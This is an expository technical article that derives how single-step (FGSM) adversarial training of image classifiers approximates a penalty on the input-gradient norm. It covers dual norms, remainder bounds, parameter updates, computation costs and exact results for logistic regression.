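# Single-step adversarial training as a penalty on the input gradient

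## Small perturbations, input gradients and dual norms

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier less sensitive to small input changes chosen to cause errors. At each step, it replaces an example with a slightly altered copy that raises the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to do better on the copy. The version that needs the least computation chooses the alteration with a single gradient computation. When the alterations are small, this version is very close to ordinary training with an added penalty on how steeply the error rises as the input changes.

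The need for such training became clear in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, classified a photograph by shifting every pixel value by 0.007. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the eye does not notice it. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

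### The loss and its input gradient

A classifier here is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a probability for each possible class. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. The loss L(θ, x, y) scores the output against the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training examples small.

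To do that it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The input gradient is the other derivative. Hold θ and y fixed, and ask how the loss changes as each coordinate of x moves:

g = ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)

This vector has one entry per input coordinate. If its first entry is 3, then raising the first coordinate of x by a tiny amount t raises the loss by about 3t. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the parameter gradient, also delivers g, for the price of one pass forward through the network and one pass back. When a perturbation δ moves all the coordinates together, the separate effects add up, to a first approximation:

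L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the inner product, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ.

### How big is a small change?

A norm measures the size of a vector, and work in this field almost always uses one of three. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size, in the chosen norm, of the change δ that the attacker may make, where the attacker is the person or procedure that picks δ.

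The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software usually divides by 255 so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each colour value change by up to eight levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values can change at once, each in its own direction. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this budget, and *SORA* (2026), on fast adversarial training, still lists it for the single-step method.

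The value of ε means little without its norm. If every one of the 3,072 values moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.031, ℓ2 size about 1.74 and ℓ1 size about 96. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says ℓ∞ is popular because it allows the widest range of perturbations for the same ε. It does allow the widest range, since the largest absolute entry of a vector never exceeds its ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, but this is a slightly odd reason for its popularity because ε can differ between norms. None of the three norms captures what people see. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the norm as a threat model, valuable because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

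### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The bracketed term is the worst-case loss for one example. The attacker maximises the loss inside the bracket, and the trainer minimises the whole objective. This objective is appealing because it does not depend on how an attacker searches. If the worst-case loss at an example is small enough, no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer there.

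The bracket is hard to compute. As a function of δ, the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. An algorithm that climbs uphill will reach the top of one, but reaching it doesn't show whether the allowed region contains a higher one. The problem is hard for other algorithms too. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For such networks, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether the output stays below a threshold over a whole region is coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer and a single output. A fast general method would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

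Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a concrete example of the difficulty. The construction starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. It turns this formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one hidden layer with four ReLU units per clause. The network's largest output over all these inputs is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment can satisfy. Computing that maximum would therefore settle whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of a hard problem. For a two-class classifier with one output, the loss is monotonic in that output, so maximising the loss is no easier. Adding a little random noise to all the weights does not make the problem easy either. These are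 worst-case results, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are this hard to maximise over.

Exact solvers exist. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that an early one could take a few hours on a single input for a network with 300 hidden units. Solvers have improved a good deal since, but training would require solving the problem for every example, and again each time the parameters change.

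So in practice everyone approximates, and some evidence suggests that this works better than the theory predicts. Mądry and colleagues took five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran gradient searches from 100,000 random points within the budget for each image. The searches ended at many different places, but the loss values were close together, with no outliers. They concede that this does not rule out a much higher, isolated peak that gradient searches seldom find.

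### One step or several

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the crudest approximation in use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its linear approximation around x and solved the attacker's problem for that instead. Under an ℓ∞ budget the solution is

δ = ε · sign(g)

so every coordinate moves by the full ε, upwards where the input gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The attack costs one gradient computation. The FGSM loss is the true loss at the point where this step lands, L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y). Single-step adversarial training minimises it, either alone or mixed with the loss on the clean input; Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the two in equal parts.

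Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient at each point that it reaches:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which under an ℓ∞ budget moves any coordinate outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge. The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because optimisers usually minimise, although it increases the loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two pixel levels each and a budget of eight levels, from a random starting point. Seven steps in one direction would cover fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the perturbation within the budget. PGD-10 is the same attack with ten steps. Each step needs its own gradient, so seven-step training needs seven extra gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM training.

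Both attacks choose a perturbation within the budget, so neither can produce a loss above the worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all allowed perturbations. The FGSM loss may be well below that maximum. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven-step PGD and 45.8% after twenty-step PGD. For at least a tenth of the test images, FGSM failed although a harmful perturbation existed within the same budget. Accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 45.8%, and these results don't show how much lower it could be. Zhao warns more generally that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

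### The dual norm

What is the most that the linear approximation can rise within the budget? That amounts to making g·δ as large as possible while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The dual norm of g is the answer for a budget of one:

‖g‖∗ = max g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

For a budget of ε the maximum is ε‖g‖∗, since scaling δ scales the inner product by the same factor.

Hölder's inequality supplies the dual norm in closed form. Schmidt (2014), in *CPSC 540 Notes on Norms*, states it for the whole family of ℓp norms, in which ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ and ℓ∞ is the limiting case:

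g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1

For every g, some nonzero δ achieves equality, so the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can therefore increase the loss, to first order, in proportion to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and one with an ℓ1 budget in proportion to its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

Take an input with three coordinates, where the input gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5), and a budget of 0.1.

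| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Gain g·δ | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 | ℓ1: 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | about 0.32 | ℓ2: √10.25 ≈ 3.20 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | ℓ∞: 3 |

Under ℓ∞, each coordinate can change by up to 0.1 independently of the others, so the best perturbation changes every coordinate by the full 0.1, which is the FGSM step. Under ℓ1, the limit applies to the total change across coordinates. To first order, a unit change increases the loss by 3 in the first coordinate and by only 1 or 0.5 in the others, so the best perturbation changes only the first. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls this one-step attack the fast gradient method.

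The best direction under one norm is a poor choice under another. Suppose the attacker has the ℓ∞ budget but follows the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1. The perturbation is then (0.1, −0.033, 0.017), and the gain is about 0.34, a quarter less than the sign step achieves. Conversely, under the ℓ2 budget, the sign vector scaled to length 0.1 gains about 0.26, a fifth less than the 0.32 achieved by following the gradient.

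### The formula and three claims about it

Putting the FGSM step into the linear approximation gives the central formula:

L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖₁

On the left stands the FGSM loss, and on the right the clean loss plus a gradient penalty, a term that grows with the size of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the version for any norm, in which an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g. They add that for perturbations of finite size the terms that the approximation drops may outweigh the one that it keeps. A trainer could minimise either side. People who call the two "equivalent" may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own test:

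1. The two losses have equal values. Strictly, they agree up to a remainder that shrinks faster than ε, which leaves open whether 8/255 is small enough for a given trained network.
2. The two losses give equal parameter updates. Training follows the slope of the loss in θ, and two functions can nearly agree in value at a point while sloping differently there. There is a specific reason to check: as Goodfellow and colleagues note, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent on the FGSM loss takes no account of how the attack will change when the parameters do. An explicit penalty has to differentiate g itself with respect to θ.
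3. Training on either one protects against the worst case. The penalty uses the slope at the clean input and FGSM tests one further point, while the worst case ranges over every perturbation in the budget. If the loss bends in between, both quantities can be low while a harmful perturbation remains, and in the collapse known as catastrophic overfitting a network trained with FGSM resists FGSM and almost nothing else.

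## From a single attack step to a penalty on the gradient

Deriving the formula takes three steps, each of which makes a different assumption about the loss. The first replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the clean input, the second finds the allowed perturbation that most increases this approximation, and the third puts that perturbation back into the loss. Lyu, Huang and Liang wrote out these steps for a general norm in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), about a year after FGSM appeared.

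### The derivation

Start with an exact statement:

L(θ, x + δ, y) = L(θ, x, y) + g·δ + R(δ)

Here R(δ) is the remainder, the error of the linear approximation. The equation holds by definition, so the only substantive claim is that R is small. If the loss is differentiable at x, R(δ) shrinks faster than ‖δ‖ as δ approaches zero. This step requires only differentiability at x, so the loss may have kinks elsewhere.

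The maximum of g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖g‖∗, attained at δ = εu, where u has size one and g·u = ‖g‖∗. For an ℓ∞ budget u is sign(g), and for an ℓ2 budget it is g/‖g‖₂. This step requires no smoothness, because g is fixed. The direction u is meaningful only if g is nonzero. When g = 0, no direction increases the loss to first order, and the FGSM step leaves the input unchanged.

Substituting εu for δ gives

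L(θ, x + εu, y) = L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖∗ + R(εu)

In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) state this as a lemma without the last term, so their version is exact for the linearised loss and approximate for the real one. They also apply the lemma repeatedly to describe multi-step attacks. To first order, each step raises the loss by the step size times the dual norm of the gradient at the point where the step starts.

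The same argument applies to the worst-case loss. Let r be the largest absolute value of R(δ) within the budget. No perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖∗ + r, and the single step raises it by at least ε‖g‖∗ − r. The worst-case loss therefore exceeds the single-step loss by at most 2r, so one gradient step is nearly as good as any attack when the budget is small enough.

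### How large is the remainder?

Differentiability at x says that the remainder shrinks faster than ε, but not how fast. A rate requires an assumption about how quickly the input gradient changes. Suppose it is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient by at most Kt, with both measured in the ℓ2 norm. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, a paper on selecting input features with neural networks, give the full proof, and it is short. Walk in a straight line from x to x + δ. The change in loss equals the average gradient along the way, multiplied by δ. At a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most Kt‖δ‖₂, and the average of t from 0 to 1 is one half. So

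|R(δ)| ≤ (K/2)‖δ‖₂²

With an ℓ2 budget this is at most Kε²/2. With an ℓ∞ budget the bound grows to Kdε²/2, because a perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has ℓ2 length ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and the usual ε = 8/255, the ℓ∞ bound is about 1.5K, compared with about 0.0005K for an ℓ2 budget of the same numerical size. Measuring changes in the gradient in the ℓ1 norm and changes in the input in the ℓ∞ norm removes the factor d, but K itself may then be up to d times larger.

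ReLU networks do not satisfy the assumption that input gradients are locally Lipschitz, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Huang and colleagues claim that layering ReLU or other common activation functions gives locally Lipschitz input gradients because the functions themselves are Lipschitz, but a function can be Lipschitz while its slope jumps. As Johnson and Rim (2026) describe in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, a ReLU network is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) wherever the same units stay active. When one unit switches on or off, the matrix changes abruptly by a term of rank one.

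For small ε, the equivalence still holds. If every allowed perturbation keeps x within one such region, the only curvature comes from the cross-entropy at the end, and the ε² bound applies. The gradient can jump at the edge of the region, and if it does, the remainder grows in proportion to the distance past the edge rather than the square of that distance. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, cover both cases with ω(ε), the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation over perturbations of size up to ε. The worst-case loss is then at most L + ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε), with no smoothness assumption beyond the existence of g. Nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly except for the simplest networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling.

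### An example with curvature

Take again g = (3, −1, 0.5), and let the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, be 2I everywhere, where I is the identity matrix. The remainder is then half of δ·(2Iδ), which is ‖δ‖₂². The FGSM perturbation (ε, −ε, ε) gives

gain = 4.5ε + 3ε²

At ε = 0.1 the loss rises by 0.48, while the penalty formula gives 0.45. At ε = 1 it rises by 7.5, while the formula gives 4.5. Increasing the budget tenfold makes the linear term ten times larger and the remainder a hundred times larger, from 0.03 to 3. Here K = 2 and d = 3, so the bound Kdε²/2 is 3ε², and the remainder equals this bound at both budgets.

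FGSM finds the worst case at both budgets in this example, because coordinate i contributes gᵢδᵢ + δᵢ² to the gain, which is largest when δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). The penalty formula still understates the damage by 40% at ε = 1. The formula can therefore be inaccurate even when the attack is optimal, although for a linear loss the attack is optimal and the formula is exact.

### The weight of the penalty: ε or ε/2

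How strong a penalty a given training run corresponds to depends on what the trainer does with the clean inputs. Training on perturbed inputs alone gives a weight of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues instead averaged the clean and perturbed losses, and Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues deals with that case. It compares two training losses:

½[ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + εu, y) ]  and  L(θ, x, y) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗

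By the proposition, the equal mix of clean and perturbed losses matches the clean loss plus a penalty of (ε/2)‖g‖∗, up to first order in ε. This is because the clean half contributes no penalty and the perturbed half contributes half of ε‖g‖∗. If the clean loss has weight α in the mix, the penalty's weight is (1 − α)ε.

The factor of two matters when comparing published results. To first order, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs with a budget of 8/255 is equivalent to training on perturbed inputs alone with a budget of 4/255, because both correspond to a penalty with weight 4/255. The two procedures differ beyond first order, as the example above shows.

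| Training loss | Rise over clean loss, ε = 0.1 | Predicted | Rise over clean loss, ε = 1 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed inputs only, budget ε | 0.48 | 0.45 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Equal mix, budget ε | 0.24 | 0.225 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Perturbed inputs only, budget ε/2 | 0.2325 | 0.225 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

The lower two rows have the same prediction, but the curvature term is twice as large in the mix, because halving the budget divides that term by four and averaging with the clean loss divides it by two.

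### Why the parameter updates agree

Adding ε²·sin(θ/ε²) to a loss changes its value by at most ε² but changes its slope in θ by up to 1. Showing that two losses are close in value therefore doesn't show that their parameter updates are close, which requires a separate argument.

The perturbation εu depends on θ because g does, so by the chain rule, the derivative of the single-step loss with respect to θ has two parts. The first is the parameter gradient at the perturbed input, with the perturbation held fixed. The second comes from the perturbation changing with θ. FGSM code computes only the first part. It builds the perturbed input, detaches it from the computation graph and backpropagates as if that input had come from the dataset.

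Under an ℓ∞ budget, the omitted part is zero as long as no coordinate of g is exactly zero. Each coordinate of ε·sign(g) is then plus or minus ε, and a tiny change in θ flips no sign, so the derivative of the shift is zero.

Under an ℓ2 budget the shift does turn as θ changes, but its length stays at ε. A vector of constant length can only move at right angles to itself. Since the shift points along g, its movement is orthogonal to g. The omitted part is the inner product of this movement, which is of order ε, with the input gradient at the shifted point, which differs from g by at most Kε. The product is therefore of order ε². (This argument fails close to g = 0, where the direction of g can swing round abruptly.)

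If the perturbation exactly maximises the loss within the budget, the omitted part is zero wherever the maximiser moves smoothly with θ. The omitted part is the product of the input gradient at the maximiser and the maximiser's derivative with respect to θ. The input gradient is nonzero but perpendicular to the boundary of the allowed region, and the maximiser can only move along that boundary as θ changes, so the product vanishes. In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) argue instead that the omitted part is generally nonzero because the constraint is active, and that methods which drop it are therefore approximating. Their main conclusion, that these methods amount to penalising the input gradient, does not depend on that claim.

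What remains is to compare the computed part with the update from an explicit penalty. Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row per parameter and one column per input coordinate, whose entries say how each parameter's gradient changes as each input coordinate moves. Expanding the parameter gradient around the clean input gives

∇_θ L(θ, x + εu, y) ≈ ∇_θ L(θ, x, y) + εMu

The derivative of ‖g‖∗ with respect to g is u, which is sign(g) for the ℓ1 norm and g/‖g‖₂ for the ℓ2 norm. By the chain rule, the derivative of the penalty ε‖g‖∗ with respect to θ is εMu, the same term as in the adversarial training update. The two updates therefore agree to first order, and the error is of order ε² if M is Lipschitz in the input. Agreement between the updates requires more smoothness than agreement in value, because M contains second derivatives.

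This is easy to check with one parameter and one input. Let L = θ²x²/2, with θ = x = 1, so the input gradient is g = θ²x = 1. The FGSM update uses the slope with respect to θ at the perturbed input, θ(x + ε)² = 1 + 2ε + ε². The penalised loss θ²x²/2 + εθ²x has slope 1 + 2ε with respect to θ. The slopes are 1.21 and 1.20 at ε = 0.1, and 4 and 3 at ε = 1.

At small budgets, then, the limitation that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in the sign function's zero derivative costs nothing to first order.

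### A finite difference in place of double backpropagation

An explicit penalty requires the derivative of g with respect to θ, and FGSM training never computes one. The information comes from the shift. Subtract the parameter gradient at x from the parameter gradient at x + εu, and the result is approximately εMu. Ororbia and colleagues make this the basis of a general algorithm. They choose a penalty weight λ and a separate small step φ, and estimate the penalty's update by a finite difference, the change over a small step divided by the size of the step. Adding the clean loss gives the full update:

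(1 − λ/φ) ∇_θ L(θ, x, y) + (λ/φ) ∇_θ L(θ, x + φu, y)

When λ = φ = ε, the clean term drops out, leaving FGSM training on perturbed inputs alone. When φ = ε and λ = ε/2, the clean and perturbed losses are weighted equally, which again gives the weight from Proposition 3. Lyu and colleagues regarded training on the perturbed inputs as only an approximation to the penalised objective. Ororbia and colleagues reply that it does optimise that objective. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since a finite difference is an approximate derivative.

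This form of the update shows that ε sets both the strength of the penalty and the step of the finite difference in FGSM training, so a stronger penalty comes with a cruder estimate of it. To keep the step small while raising the weight, λ/φ must exceed 1. The clean gradient then has a negative coefficient, which no mixture of clean and perturbed examples can produce.

Finlay and Oberman use a squared penalty and choose its weight separately from the step size. They fix the step at 0.01, set the weight to 0.1 or 1, and treat the direction of the step as a constant, as FGSM code does. They also argue that the finite-difference error is useful. An exact penalty depends only on the slope at x, but the difference between the losses at two points also depends on how the loss curves between them, so keeping that difference small discourages curvature too.

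The main practical attraction of FGSM training is that it needs relatively little computation. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes, one of each to find the perturbation and one of each to update the parameters. Lyu and colleagues say this takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training. *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (2022) also finds a doubling, counting six units of work for an ordinary update and six more for each attack step. If the software skips the parameter gradients, which the attack does not use, the attack step takes four units and the full update takes ten instead of twelve.

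Double backpropagation also starts with a forward and a backward pass to get g, but it then differentiates through both, which takes more arithmetic and more memory for intermediate results. Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Their CIFAR-10 training took about 2 hours with no defence, a little over 5 with the finite-difference penalty and 11 to 12 with seven-step adversarial training. Huang and colleagues report a wider gap on a small table of protein measurements from mice. Their method took 215 seconds without any stability term, 312 with adversarial perturbations and 553 with a gradient-norm penalty, so the penalty added about three and a half times as much time as the perturbations did. The timings for the penalty varied by about 60 seconds, and a small tabular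 problem is weak evidence about image networks, but the penalty was slower, as the operation counts suggest.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derives rules that cut the computation in double backpropagation by about a third for one related family of penalties when the activations are piecewise linear, such as ReLU. Johnson and Rim avoid input gradients altogether by identifying sensitive directions from the pattern of active units. On MNIST, their regulariser takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, so it is an alternative to multi-step training but saves no computation over FGSM.

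### The norm and its square

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that double backpropagation corresponds to training with ℓ2 attacks. This is true of the operation but not quite of the original method. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced double backpropagation in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. As Etmann writes it, their objective is

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖g‖₂²

with the norm squared, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the same form, adding that Drucker and Le Cun used a quadratic loss where later work uses cross-entropy. The single-step attack leads to ε‖g‖₂, without the square.

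Squaring the norm hardly matters for a single example, since whatever lowers the norm also lowers its square, but it changes the balance between examples. The derivative of ‖g‖² is 2‖g‖ times the derivative of ‖g‖, so the squared penalty acts on each example in proportion to how steep the loss already is there. If two examples have gradient norms of 4.5 and 0.45, lowering either norm by 0.1 reduces the unsquared penalty by the same amount, but it reduces the squared penalty by 0.89 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The squared penalty therefore acts mostly on the steepest examples and very little on those that are already flat, while the unsquared penalty acts on each example with the same strength until its gradient reaches zero.

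The squared gradient norm also corresponds to an attacker. Finlay and Oberman remove the hard budget and let the attacker use a perturbation δ of any size, but subtract ‖δ‖²/(2c) from its gain, where c is a constant. To first order, a perturbation of size s then gains s‖g‖∗ − s²/(2c), which is largest at s = c‖g‖∗, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖∗². This attacker makes larger changes to examples with larger gradients, whereas FGSM moves every example by the same ε. For the hard budget, Finlay and Oberman print the weight of the unsquared penalty as one over the budget. This must be an error, since a larger budget has to give a larger penalty.

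Squaring the norm has the technical advantage of making the penalty smooth at g = 0, where the norm itself has a kink. In ReLU networks, neither version is smooth everywhere. Etmann shows that losses built from the input gradients of such networks jump as the inputs or parameters vary, but argues that averaging over a batch of examples makes this a minor problem in practice.

### Small budgets and large ones

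None of this shows that the two methods produce the same network. Suppose a single input number moves by δ, and the loss changes by

(2 − θ)δ + θδ²

where the parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and does not affect the clean loss. Raising θ makes the loss flatter at the clean input and more curved away from it. The penalty is ε(2 − θ), so its minimum is at θ = 1 for every budget. FGSM adds 2ε − θ(ε − ε²) to the clean loss. For budgets below 1 this also has its minimum at θ = 1, but for budgets above 1 the minimum moves to θ = 0. At ε = 2, the network that minimises the penalty has an FGSM gain of 6, and the one it rejects has a gain of 4. At small budgets the values, updates and minimisers all match, and at large ones the two objectives want opposite things.

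The FGSM loss equals the penalised loss plus the remainder, which also depends on θ. Training on the FGSM loss can therefore accept a steeper slope if a change in curvature offsets it, whereas the penalised loss leaves out the remainder and so doesn't allow this trade. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats a related, older objection that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains a network only very near its training examples. It also mentions evidence that combining a gradient penalty with adversarial training improves robustness.

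Even a small budget does not guarantee that single-step adversarial training and the gradient penalty end at similar networks. A discrepancy of order ε² in the updates moves a minimum only slightly if the objective curves up steeply around it. But large networks usually have long, nearly flat valleys of good solutions, where a small change in the objective can move the minimum a long way. Small discrepancies can also accumulate over the thousands of updates in training.

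Whether a budget ε is small depends on the network. The remainder is at most Kdε²/2, which is smaller than the linear term ε‖g‖₁ only when ε is below 2‖g‖₁/(Kd). In the three-coordinate example, this threshold is 1.5. Successful training lowers the threshold. If the penalty halves the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and K stays the same, the threshold also halves.

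## Linear models, where the worst case has a formula

A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it has no curvature. For a single score, the attacker's problem has an exact solution at any perturbation budget. We can therefore compare the worst-case loss, the FGSM loss and the gradient penalty directly, without estimating a remainder.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a two-class classifier with weights w and an offset b. It computes the score w·x + b and turns it into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is

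L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This falls steadily as m rises, so the attacker only has to make the margin as small as possible. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and under an ℓ∞ budget the margin can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case loss is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula. For linear models, FGSM finds the worst case exactly. The input gradient is g = −σ(−m)·y·w, so its signs are the same at every input with the same label, and the sign step lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the largest possible amount. More steps can't lower it further, so PGD reduces to FGSM, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The FGSM parameter update is also the exact gradient of the worst-case loss, as long as no weight is zero.

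The gradient penalty is not exact. The ℓ1 norm of g is σ(−m)‖w‖₁, which gives the penalised loss

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ε·σ(−m)·‖w‖₁

If an example has margin 3, the weight norm ‖w‖₁ is 20 and the budget is 0.1, the attack lowers the margin by 2, to 1, and raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.313. The penalised loss is 0.143, so the penalty accounts for only a little over a third of the rise.

The score is linear, so all of the error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy. The loss rises by 0.047 per unit of lost margin at margin 3 and by 0.269 at margin 1, nearly six times as fast. The penalty uses the rate at margin 3 for the whole drop. Adding the second-order term brings the estimated loss to 0.234, which is still too low. With a budget of 0.01, the margin falls by only 0.2, and the penalty estimates a rise of 0.0095, compared with a true rise of 0.0104.

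### Weight decay and the fading penalty

The worst-case formula subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, inside the logarithm. ℓ1 weight decay, commonly used to keep the weights small, adds a similar term, λ‖w‖₁, to the training loss, outside the logarithm. The table compares the two objectives for the same weight norm and budget, with λ = ε.

| Margin | Clean loss | Gradient penalty | Exact worst case | ℓ1 weight decay |
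|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 4.954 | 5.007 | 5.049 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.693 | 2.127 | 2.693 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.143 | 0.313 | 2.049 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 2.000 |

In every row, the penalised loss is at most the worst-case loss, and the loss with weight decay at λ = ε is at least the worst-case loss. The first bound holds because the penalised loss follows a tangent to a convex curve, and a tangent never lies above the curve. The second holds because losing one unit of margin never raises the cross-entropy by more than one. The three losses nearly agree on badly misclassified examples, where the curve is almost straight, and differ more on examples that the classifier gets right.

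Once the classifier is confident enough about an example, the adversarial term almost disappears, while weight decay still adds 2. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues call weight decay the more "worst case" of the two.

The adversarial term fades only where the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Multiplying the weights and the offset by ten leaves every prediction the same, but it multiplies both the margin and ε‖w‖₁ by ten. In the example above, they become 30 and 20, and the worst-case loss drops to almost nothing. With the original weights and a doubled budget of 0.2, the attack lowers the margin by 4, which is enough to flip the prediction. Scaling by ten then raises the worst-case loss from 1.3 to 10. Goodfellow and colleagues note that when a model underfits, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

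The gradient penalty shrinks in both cases, which is a serious fault. At a budget of 0.2, the penalised loss is 0.24 before the scaling and practically zero after it, although the attack still flips the prediction. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, larger weights can bring its penalised loss arbitrarily close to zero, even if the attack changes its predictions. FGSM training avoids this problem in a linear model because it uses the loss at the attacked point.

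Even where the adversarial term eventually fades, it affects how quickly training reaches a robust classifier. On linearly separable data, ordinary gradient descent also tends towards the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is the most robust to ℓ2 perturbations. But *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many iterations to reach a large margin, while gradient-based adversarial training needs only polynomially many.

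### Weight decay on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression model that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean test images and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget for this model, so 99% is also the worst-case error rate.

The comparison with weight decay used a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. With ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but had no regularisation benefit.

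They attribute this to weight decay overestimating the attacker. In a classifier with several classes, weight decay treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, though usually no single perturbation lines up with all the weight vectors. They expect the overestimate to be even larger in a network with several hidden layers. The explanation is plausible, but the hundredfold gap between 0.25 and 0.0025 is hard to interpret because 0.25 limits a change to the input, while 0.0025 multiplies a sum over all the weights that feed hundreds of hidden units. The experiment shows that first-layer weight decay was a poor substitute for adversarial training in this network, but it provides little evidence about logistic regression, where the two methods are much closer.

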